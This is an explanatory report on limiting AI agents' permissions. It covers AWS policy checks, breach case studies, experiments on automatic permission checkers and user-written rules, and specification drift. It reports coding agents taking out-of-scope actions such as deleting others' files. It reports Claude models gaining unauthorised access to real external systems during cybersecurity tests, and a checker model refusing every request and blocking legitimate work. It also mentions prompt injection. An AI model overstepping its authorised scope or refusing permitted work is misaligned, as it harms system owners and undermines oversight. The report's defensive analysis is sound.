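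AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets people start and stop only the servers labelled with their own user name. The new policy allows the same two actions but drops the label condition. The new policy fails the check, although a reviewer comparing only the lists of actions would see no difference.

The same article builds the checks into the process for approving code changes. One check compares each policy with a reference policy that forbids passing any role from a group marked as sensitive, and a second compares it with a list of forbidden actions. In the example, a developer proposes a policy that allows passing an administrator role from that group and using every database action beginning with "Delete". The policy fails the first check because of the administrator role and the second because the wildcard includes deleting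 a whole table. The system posts the result as a comment on the proposed change.

None of this tests whether the reference itself is correct, so the circularity argument still applies. If the invoice agent's previous policy allowed refunds that the owner never authorised, a new policy that still allows them would pass a comparison with the previous policy but fail one with the security team's boundary from release 1.

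AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes its sample references as demonstrations and makes customers responsible for testing whether a reference suits their own environment. The checks also consider only the text of the policies, so they can't, for example, compare rules that depend on whether an account belongs to a particular organisation.

Writing a good reference is hard, and *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, a talk on AWS's Access Analyzer, points out that few customers have the skills to specify security properties formally. Access Analyzer therefore derives properties itself, such as "someone outside the company can read this bucket", and the customer then decides which ones are intended. This is much easier than writing a specification from nothing.

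The customer only reviews the access that the tool reports. For outside access, the customer chooses a zone of trust, usually an account or the whole organisation. AWS treats any sharing inside that zone as safe and doesn't report it. If the zone is the whole organisation and the invoice agent gained access to salary files in another department's account, this analysis would miss it. A separate analysis covers internal access, but only to resources that the customer has selected as critical. So the customer first has to make some independent judgement about what could go wrong.

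### Two failures and a measurement

In March 2019, an attacker exploited a misconfigured firewall server at Capital One, a US bank, and obtained the credentials of the role the server ran under. The role could list the bank's 700-plus storage buckets and read files in many of them. The attacker copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, Capital One said that the role did not ordinarily list buckets.

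That detail makes the breach a good argument for derived rules. A policy generated from the role's ordinary activity would not have included permission to list buckets, so the attacker would have had to guess their names. It is less clear whether the policy would have blocked reading the files, because file reads are data events and a developer would have had to choose that permission by hand. A written ceiling barring the firewall's role from reading customer data could have stopped the copying directly. Access Analyzer wasn't available at the time of the breach. AWS launched it in late 2019 and added policy generation in 2021.

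The other failure was in a policy that AWS maintains. AWS Support's automated systems use a role that exists in every customer's account. From 23:48 UTC on December 21, 2021, until 08:23 the next morning, the role's policy mistakenly included permission to read files in Amazon S3. JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies* objected that customers could not delete the role and that it could retrieve any unencrypted file from any bucket. AWS (2021) replied that nobody had used or could have used the permission, because only a few tightly controlled support systems can take on the role, and those systems have no function for reading files.

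P was larger for eight and a half hours, while R stayed the same. Customers could confirm the change in P because AWS publishes changes to these policies, but they couldn't confirm R because nobody outside AWS could inspect the support systems. They also couldn't rely on SCPs, their own permission ceilings, because AWS classes the support role as service-linked and SCPs don't apply to such roles. They could check their logs for file reads if they had turned on data event recording. Comparing the policy with its previous version would have flagged the new permission, and AWS promised additional safeguards against granting data access by mistake.

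Most published measurements of over-permission in the cloud come from companies that sell tools for reducing it. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported in 2022 that 99% of the cloud identities it examined had permissions they had not used for 60 days. Microsoft reported that identities used 2% of their granted permissions in 2023. These numbers measure different things. The 99% includes any identity with even one unused permission, and the 2% depends heavily on wildcards, since one rule allowing all storage actions grants dozens of permissions.

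Neither figure shows how many permissions were unauthorised. The owner still wants the permission to start the tax-statement server, for example, even though it goes unused for most of the year. AWS also bases its reports of unused permissions on a role's identity policies, so they may list permissions that a boundary or SCP already blocks. The measurements do support the weaker conclusion that policies written by hand usually allow much more than is done under them.

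### Three places to limit an agent

AWS's current advice for agents combines the two approaches. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends generating a baseline policy from CloudTrail logs, then placing a boundary on every agent's role and SCPs over every account that runs agents. It also separates the identities involved in an agent's request, because each is a place to set limits:

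| Identity | What to limit there | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Service: the role the agent runs under | Broad capabilities, through the role's policy and boundary | Storage, the customer database and email, with no refunds |
| Transaction: one call or task | The operation in hand, through a policy attached to temporary credentials | Only files belonging to customer c17, for 15 minutes |
| User: the person the agent is acting for | That person's own access, which the resource checks from a token | Only customers in this support clerk's region |

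The transaction limit is the most useful addition for agents. The invoice agent's role must let it read every customer's invoices, because any customer might write in, but the agent needs only one customer's invoices to answer a message. Before each task, the surrounding program can request temporary credentials with a session policy, an extra policy that narrows the role's permissions for that session. AWS recommends that these credentials last 15 to 60 minutes. Text planted in customer c17's email could then expose only c17's invoices.

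However, the program has to include a session policy when it requests credentials. Otherwise, AWS creates a default one, and the session keeps all the permissions that the role and its boundary allow. The agent would work normally, so nobody would notice the omission from its behaviour. A team could test for it by having the agent try to read a dummy customer's invoice during another customer's task.

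The service limit is looser when tools share infrastructure. An AgentCore gateway runs under a single role that must cover the needs of all the tools behind it. AWS therefore advises restricting each tool separately through the credentials the gateway uses to reach it, and passing on the user's identity so the tool can apply that user's limits too.

The guidance also warns against widening an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating whether the request was legitimate. Tools for fixing refusals encourage this habit. The guidance also tells teams to review permissions every quarter and remove those no longer required. If the invoice agent's team looks back 90 days each time, the permission to start the tax-statement server will appear unused in three reviews out of four, and someone who knows about the January job will have to make sure it is kept.

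## Do rules written in advance keep agents within bounds?

Two experiments from 2026 tested rules from different sources, which may explain their seemingly conflicting results. In one, researchers gave automatic permission checkers complete and correct rules stating exactly what the user had authorised, and the checkers made far fewer mistakes than they had without them. In the other, participants wrote their own standing rules for an AI assistant and let through more unrequested actions than people who approved every action one by one.

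### Three automatic checkers

Yang and colleagues tested the model-based permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. The main tasks came from AmPermBench, a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). It contains 128 requests for an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches of code. Some requests name a single job. Others mention only "the stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers, a description that matches several jobs, including other people's. An answer key lists what the agent may change for each request.

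The researchers ran each task in a fresh container. They counted a recorded action as authorised if the answer key allowed all its named targets, and as out of scope otherwise.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

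These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions, but each checker's block rates for out-of-scope and authorised actions can be compared. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones, and Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. Only Claude Code blocked a larger share of out-of-scope actions (46%) than of authorised ones (37%). None of these differences was statistically significant, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was out of scope.

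### Why stronger models and more context did not help

Yang and colleagues first sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from each vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. (The starting figures differ from the table because the checkers' decisions vary between runs.) Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, its false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

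The researchers then had nine models judge the same 227 actions using one procedure. Miss rates for out-of-scope actions ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated these from authorised actions still missed 29% of them and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

More information about the targets did not reduce misses overall either. The models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions with the basic input, 62% when they also saw the output of earlier tool calls, and 59% when they saw each target's current owner and status as well. The additions reduced false blocks, though, from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied widely by model. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

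A checker can use a fact about a target only if it has a rule to compare that fact with. For example, knowing that a file belongs to Bob helps only if the user limited the job to her own files. The unstated rules behind 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions were restrictions like this on the target's owner, environment or software component.

The count of 132 shows that the answer key contained limits the requests left out, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a mechanical application of each request's own limits. Even a stronger model could only guess at the omitted limits, and a sensible guess might be wrong, since a user who asks an agent to clear "the stale jobs" may mean everyone's. The high miss rates therefore mostly reflect missing information and are only weak evidence of poor judgement.

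### Supplying the missing rules

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues wrote eight scope statements, covering each type of task in each environment, and added the relevant one to each request. One statement permits deleting only files in the development environment that belong to a user called alex and are part of the "auth" component. The statements give conditions rather than a list of permitted objects, so a checker still has to work out whether a target qualifies. The researchers then resubmitted the same recorded actions.

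| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% (two runs) | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Misses and false blocks both fell, although the drop in Codex's false blocks was just short of statistical significance. Simply making a checker more cautious would have reduced misses but increased false blocks.

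Extra context also became useful once the rules were there. Under the common procedure, the scope statements alone cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs brought it to 2%, and adding the targets' attributes brought it to 1%.

Job cancellations show why the models needed both the rule and the tool outputs. A cancellation command may contain only the job's identifier, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. With the rule but no tool outputs, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, about as many as without the rule (55%). With both, they missed 4%. The invoice agent could have the same problem. If a call contains only an invoice number, a rule limiting the agent to customer c17's records can't be enforced unless the enforcement point can look up whose invoice it is.

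Some of the remaining misses had a different cause. Codex's checker rates how clearly the user authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is, and it approved some actions despite rating their authorisation low. In the second run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always mentioning that the action was reversible or small.

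Claude Code's checker accepts standing rules written in ordinary prose, but Anthropic warns that a developer's exception can override an organisation's "soft deny" rule. An organisation can enforce its firm limits outside the model by using deny rules in centrally managed settings. These rules take effect before the checker sees the action, and developers can't override them.

### When the agent reads the rules too

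Yang and colleagues also had each agent repeat all 128 tasks with the scope statements included in the requests. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 reruns. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished after trying to write to memory files, which it wasn't allowed to do.

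The reruns show that agents behave better when they know the limits. They don't show how well the checkers work, because no out-of-scope action reached a checker. The experiment also didn't test whether an attacker could persuade an agent to ignore the statements by planting instructions in a file. This might have worked, because the statements were only prompt text.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect when they removed a statement of scope. They gave Claude Code pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the user consented to. Without that statement, the share of runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Qu and colleagues suspect that agents given an explicit boundary match their actions to its wording and stop working out what the user would want. This is a problem for a benchmark meant to test judgement,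 but an owner may be happy with an agent that follows the wording, at least until a case arises that it doesn't cover.

### Rules taken from the answer key

The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers derived the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key. When applied to the original requests, the statements give the same verdict as the key on all 389 combinations of request and target that came up. The rules therefore matched A, the authorised actions, as the benchmark defined it. The results show what checkers and agents can do with complete and correct rules, but not how an owner would get such rules.

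Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or mistaken rules, which may help much less. In another experiment they cite, researchers clarified only the environment terms in a request, and agents still acted on the wrong target in 40–49% of the runs that changed something.

The benchmark's requests are also deliberately ambiguous, so rules would probably make less difference to everyday requests, many of which are already clear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of failure across a wider range of work, covering 69 types of task. Agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. This second benchmark has the same lead author as AmPermBench and makes requests vague in similar ways, so it is not a fully independent check.

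Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, came closer to testing rules written in advance. He used 2,643 synthetic actions to test models that score an action against a list of rules, such as whether it permanently deletes data. Each rule was a one-sentence definition in one condition, and the other condition added examples and counterexamples showing where the rule stopped applying. Two language models wrote separate versions of the examples and counterexamples from the definitions and the labellers' rulebook, without seeing the test actions or their labels.

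With the version written by Claude Opus 5.5, all 23 models tested detected a larger share of hazards, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Jev 1.14's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Three strong models kept most of the gain when the same boundaries were written as ordinary paragraphs, so the information seems to have mattered more than the format.

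These rules were only partly independent of the answers. Their writers didn't copy the answers, but they used the same rulebook as the labellers, and Opus had itself relabelled every case. Beno also helped build the commercial policy engine he was choosing a model for. A company without a rulebook would have to write one first, which is probably the hardest part.

### Asking people to write the rules

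Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied permission rules written by ordinary users. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

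One group approved or denied every action. A second had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group began by setting four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, participants chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. (Five required actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.)

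| | Approved every action | Automatic reviewer | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions was high in all three groups. The rules cut the number of prompts, but the study did not show that they saved time overall.

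Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 rule writers faced 245 overreach actions between them:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

So 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a person's approval. When the assistant asked, the rule writers approved 66.8% of overreach actions, while people who were asked about every action approved 40.3%. Part of that gap may exist because people who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about reading messages, so the prompts went to people who were more open to it. But this can't explain the overall result, because 60% of the rule writers' overreach actions ran even when the total includes those that "never" rules stopped. The study doesn't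 establish why they approved so much. Perhaps some felt they had already dealt with the risk by setting rules.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most of the four categories, which were too broad to separate actions the user needed from overreach. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. The exception was private information, where both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know which actions were coming, so they may have wanted to decide case by case.

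Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. The study counts a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach because nobody had requested it, yet all 31 rule writers asked about the call approved it. A user who understands an action and agrees to it has authorised it, even if they didn't originally request it. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. In 56 cases, a participant who had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never do something later got a prompt about a similar overreach action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

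### Sampling and design limits

Yan at first assigned participants to the three groups at random, but later recruited people only for the rules group, which had too few participants. These later recruits make up 19 of the group's 35 members. Without them, the gap between writing rules and approving every action was 25.0 points, so they did not cause the gap.

The initial sample was also uneven, with only 16 of its 94 participants in the rules group. If participants were equally likely to be placed in each group, about 31 would be expected, and a shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance. Perhaps more people gave up on the version with the extra step of writing rules. Those who stayed might then have differed from the other groups, for instance by being more willing to click through screens.

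The result is also limited because participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study and had no real money or private data at stake. The three groups differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and which actions reached them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having users write the rules. Narrower categories might have led to fewer "ask" rules and a different result.

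### Why the two results are compatible

The scope statements in the first experiment settled every case, so the checkers only had to apply them. In the second, 81% of the rules were "ask" rules, which settle nothing in advance. An "ask" rule keeps an action outside the permission envelope until the agent proposes it, and then a person decides on the spot while looking at the agent's proposal. As with Claude Code's "don't ask again" option, the agent chooses what the person sees. An independent specification made up mostly of "ask" rules therefore loses much of its independence.

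The invoice agent's specification already states who may receive an email, so the enforcement point can allow or block each one without asking a person. With Yan's four categories, a support clerk would have to choose one answer for all messages. "Never" would stop the agent from replying, and "allow" would let it write to anyone. The clerk would probably choose "ask" and then approve hundreds of correct replies, which would make it easy to miss the one with a wrong address.

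Good rules can be very effective, but most people don't write good ones when given a few broad categories. The experiments don't show how closely a capable author could match the answer key.

### What this means for professional rule authors

Neither experiment tested professional rule authors. Yan excluded people who work in software, and the scope statements in the other study came from an answer key that no real author would have. Professionals have some clear advantages because they know what the tools do, can write conditions about owners, recipients and amounts, and can test the rules before anyone depends on them. One specification can also cover thousands of runs, which justifies more effort than a user would put into one day's errands.

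For *Let the Agent Do It?*, the nearest evidence on professionals, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 50.5% set limits before an agent starts, and 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer a prompt each time. Many also gave firm answers about particular permissions, with 61.7% saying they would never let an agent access sensitive data and 56.1% saying they would never give it administrator rights. This suggests that professionals are more willing than Yan's participants to decide permissions in advance. But the survey recorded what people said they do, and Yan's participants often approved things they had earlier said they would never allow.

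Data on actual behaviour is less encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program. (These could be shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.) Such rules settle decisions in advance but hardly limit the agent. Developers may therefore tend to make the opposite mistake from Yan's participants, writing broad "allow" rules where narrower ones would do.

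Leaving decisions to permission prompts is risky for professionals too. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while Claude Code's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the figures to support making the automatic checker the default.

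The 89% looks inconsistent with Yang and colleagues' tests, in which Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions. The likely explanation is that a checker can recognize a clearly dangerous command whoever the owner is, but deleting a colleague's old branch looks like ordinary tidying unless the checker knows that the user meant only her own branches. Automatic checkers can be good at catching obvious dangers and still need written rules for limits that depend on what the owner wants.

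Rules written by professionals can also be wrong. *Reparo* (2026), which describes a system for generating access policies, does not treat developers' existing policies as a correct standard, because errors in them are common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that research on enforcing rules for agents generally assumes the rules are correct and has not yet measured how often the people who write them make mistakes.

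The first experiment gives a professional author a reason to write down limits that seem too obvious to mention, especially whose objects the agent may touch and in which environment. The enforcement point also needs access to the facts those limits depend on. The second experiment is a reason to treat every "ask" rule as an unfinished decision. The author can often split such a rule into narrower ones, such as allowing refunds up to $50 on undisputed invoices and forbidding the rest. "Ask" can then be kept for rare cases when a person would know something the rule can't express.

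A team could also run an experiment to fill the gap between these two. One person would write rules from the agent's purpose, without seeing its logs. Someone else who knows what the owner wants would label a sample of recorded actions as authorised or not, without seeing the rules. The two error rates that Yang and colleagues used would then measure how often the written rules disagree with those labels.

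## How do permission rules and agents drift apart, and what keeps them aligned?

Permission rules that match the owner's wishes when written can be wrong six months later because developers change the agent, suppliers change its tools, or the company changes what it wants the agent to do. This growing mismatch between written rules and the system or purpose they describe is called specification drift. Each cause needs a different repair.

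### Five kinds of drift

| Kind of drift | What moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new capability falls under an old broad rule | R, the capabilities, grows | Dormant over-permission becomes usable |
| An old rule blocks new legitimate work | N, the needed actions, grows | Under-permission |
| A tool keeps its name but changes its effect | R changes, but the tool list looks the same | A rule that names the tool now allows something else |
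| Someone edits the rules to match the code | P, the permission envelope, grows to fit R | The mismatch disappears and over-permission replaces it |
| The purpose changes while the code and rules stay fixed | A, the authorised actions, changes | Either error, with no edited file to reveal it |

One kind of drift can lead to another. When a rule blocks legitimate work, the quickest way to end the complaints is to edit the rule until the code runs.

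### The invoice agent over three releases

Suppose customers ask the company to send their bills to their accountants. In release 3, the developers let the email tool write to any address, although the owner wants accountants to receive bills but nobody else. Months later, the company decides that only its staff may deal with disputed bills, but nobody changes the agent's code.

| Event | Rules regenerated from the code | Independent specification |
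|---|---|---|
| Release 1 has two lookup tools and an email tool | Allow reading any record and emailing any customer | Allows reading the records of the customer who asked, and emailing that customer |
| Release 2 adds a refund tool that the owner has not authorised | Allow refunds | Blocks refunds |
| In release 3, the agent tries to email a stranger | Allow it | Blocks it, because the rule limits recipients |
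| In release 3, the agent tries to email a customer's accountant | Allow it | Blocks it, although the owner wants it |
| A developer deletes the recipient limit to stop the failures | No change | Now allows email to anyone |
| The company reserves disputed bills for its staff | Still allow the agent to handle them | Still allows the agent to handle them |

The specification does better on the refund and the stranger only because its author wrote narrow rules. Permission for "all billing tools" would have covered refunds. (Derived rules frozen at release 1 would have blocked refunds too.)

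After the developer's edit, the two approaches treat email identically. The file still looks like an independent specification, but its rule on recipients now comes from the code. A better repair would have been to store each accountant's address in the customer's record and allow email to that address as well.

Neither approach detects the decision about disputed bills, because no tool changed and comparing the code with the rules shows nothing new. Someone has to tell the specification's author about the decision.

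### The 737 MAX: more power under the same name

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX is a grave example of a component that kept its name while its effect grew. The aircraft's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS, software that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for higher speeds. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the company determined in March 2016 that it should revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speeds.

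The revision raised the largest movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that this was much more than the original safety assessment specified.

Regulators relied on certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment that nobody had updated to cover the low-speed function, according to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had asked a team from US agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The documents Boeing submitted would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of key details, including the limits of MCAS's authority.

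Boeing's early briefings had given little reason to look closely at MCAS. Insurance Journal (2020) reported, from a US inspector general's timeline, that Boeing gave MCAS two lines in 482 slides at a 2012 meeting. Boeing presented it as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reported that the inspector general concluded Boeing later failed to tell the FAA about "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS.

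Boeing reconsidered the risk after the 2016 change. Pilots tried the revised function in a motion simulator, and the company kept its hazard rating at "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". But according to the NTSB, the simulator tests reproduced only the stabilizer's movement. They left out the faulty sensor reading that could set off MCAS and the other alarms that the same fault would cause. The Indonesian report, quoted by AirInsight, adds that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

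In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Up-to-date documents would have given the regulator a chance to question whether Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react still held for the stronger system. They might not have prevented the crashes, because the review would still have depended on those assumptions. The international team noted no concerns about the normal operation of the high-speed function, so approving the original design was not necessarily a mistake. The danger came from applying the earlier judgements to a more powerful function. A company would make the same mistake with the invoice agent if it treated its approval of "the email tool" as covering release 3.

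According to the FAA (2022), the redesigned software limits the size of an MCAS command so that the pilot keeps enough control to counter it. Indonesia's investigators recommended that the FAA review how it learns of design changes.

### Docker: an old list blocks new work

Docker runs programs in containers, which isolate them from the rest of a machine. It also restricts programs to a list of permitted system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. According to Docker, the default list leaves out around 44 of more than 300 calls, a compromise between protection and compatibility.

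In 2021, a new version of glibc, the C library that most Linux programs use, switched from the clone system call to the newer clone3 to create threads, which let a program do several things at once. Docker's list had no rule for clone3, so containers blocked it. Programs that had worked for years could no longer start threads after an update to a library their authors did not control. Pagure's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container* shows the system log from one such failure in chronyd, a program that keeps a computer's clock accurate.

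The library's developers had planned for systems without clone3. If the kernel returned "not implemented", glibc would fall back to clone, but it treated any other error as fatal. Docker's filter returned "not permitted". GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp* explains that the software starting the container had to infer which error to return for a call missing from the filter's list. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in order of age, so the software treated a call with a higher number than any on the list as newer than the list, and returned "not implemented". It treated a missing call with a lower number as one the list's author had meant to refuse.

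That guess was wrong for clone3. According to a comment on Launchpad, a bug-tracking site, developers had added rules for higher-numbered calls. Each addition was reasonable, but together they made clone3 look deliberately left out.

Allowing clone3 would have weakened the filter, because Docker restricts some uses of clone by checking the options passed with it. In clone3, those options are inside a data structure that the filter can't read. Docker's developers instead made the filter return a "not implemented" error, so glibc went back to clone and the existing checks still applied. Before the fix arrived, some users switched the filter off to get their programs running, which also removed its restrictions on every other system call.

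The enforcement point for an agent could make the same distinction. A message such as "Nobody has reviewed this tool yet, so use the old one" lets work continue within the approved limits. A refusal with no reason or alternative leaves the agent to look for another route and gives its users a reason to turn the rules off.

### Anthropic's tests: a boundary that was not there

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three cases, and in September the company added a fourth from January. In all four, models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

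In the tests, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional network. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the open connection until the July search.

The prompt described an R without internet access, but the real R included it. It's unclear from the published accounts whether the environments were open from the start or were sealed at first and opened later. Either way, nobody compared the description with the environment before the tests ran. Anthropic believes that checking every internet access path in advance would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

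The false description may also have made the models behave worse, because a model told it is offline has reason to treat a real system as part of the simulation. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as mainly an operational failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

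None of the prompts stated which systems the exercise covered. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers replayed parts of the runs with added clues that the target was not authorised. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Stating a limit can therefore help, but it can't replace closing the connection.

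Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends that prompts phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and misleads the model.

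### A release procedure

A team can catch much of this drift by comparing the agent with its written specification before every release. The generators described earlier can help, provided their output is used only for this comparison and never to grant permissions.

1. **Generate an inventory of capabilities.** A program lists the agent's tools, their arguments and effects, the credentials they use and the network addresses they can reach. It takes these from the deployed configuration as well as the source code, because an open connection may appear only in the configuration.
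2. **Compare the inventory with the specification.** The program reports capabilities with no matching entry, entries whose effects have changed, and permissions that no capability uses. For release 3, it should report that the email tool's recipients have changed from "customers" to "any address".
3. **Fail the build on anything unlisted.** The new version can't go out while an unexplained difference remains. The specification must list forbidden capabilities as well as permitted ones, or a refund tool that the owner has already considered and blocked would stop every later release.
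4. **Have the rule owner decide.** This is someone who answers for the agent's effects, such as the head of billing, and not the developer who is waiting to release. The owner can have the capability removed, leave it in place but blocked, or authorise some or all of it.
5. **Record the reason.** A later reader needs to know why the rule exists and when to reconsider it.

The record for release 3 might look like this:

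```yaml
capability: send_email to any address
first_seen: release 3
decision: allow only the customer and the accountant in the customer's record
owner: head of billing
reason: customers want their accountants to receive bills
next_review: 2027-06-30
```

The procedure takes time. If a team releases twice a week and each release produces three differences, the owner has to answer about 300 questions a year. Some answers will delay a release that customers are waiting for. An owner with too many questions may also refuse less often, as Anthropic's testers did after many permission prompts. The team can reduce the number of questions by reporting changes in effects and ignoring changes in wording. It also helps if the inventory program gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, since a language model that lists slightly different capabilities on each run would make builds fail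 at random.

The comparison also can't report a capability that the inventory missed, as happened when a scanner gave vulnerable JavaScript servers a risk score of zero. It can't correct a specification that was too broad from the start. It runs only at each release, but an outside supplier can change a tool at any time. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that an unchanged wrapper, the code through which an agent calls a service, may start calling a different program. Running the comparison every night would catch a change to the supplier's published tool list, but not a change to a tool whose description stays the same.

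A change of purpose doesn't trigger the comparison either, so the company needs a separate routine to catch such changes, such as setting a review date for every rule and asking about agents whenever it changes business policy. For the invoice agent, whoever decides that staff must handle disputed bills should have to notify the rule owner.

The weakness that is hardest to see arises when the owner settles every difference by widening the specification. Every build then passes, and the rules gradually become a copy of the code. The decision records can reveal this pattern. If the owner has authorised all of the last 50 differences in full, either the developers propose only sensible changes or the owner is approving changes without evaluating them. Reading a sample of the recorded reasons could show which.

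### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

A release check governs what an agent may do in general, but the permissions an agent needs also vary from task to task. Cloudflare, a network and security company, published a design for this in 2026, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*. It starts from task templates, which a person or an authorised system declares in advance. A template for the invoice agent might allow it to read one customer's records and send that customer one reply. The company running the agent would write the template once and use it for thousands of messages.

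When a task starts, the system combines the template with the permissions that already exist:

task ceiling = T ∩ U ∩ S ∩ O

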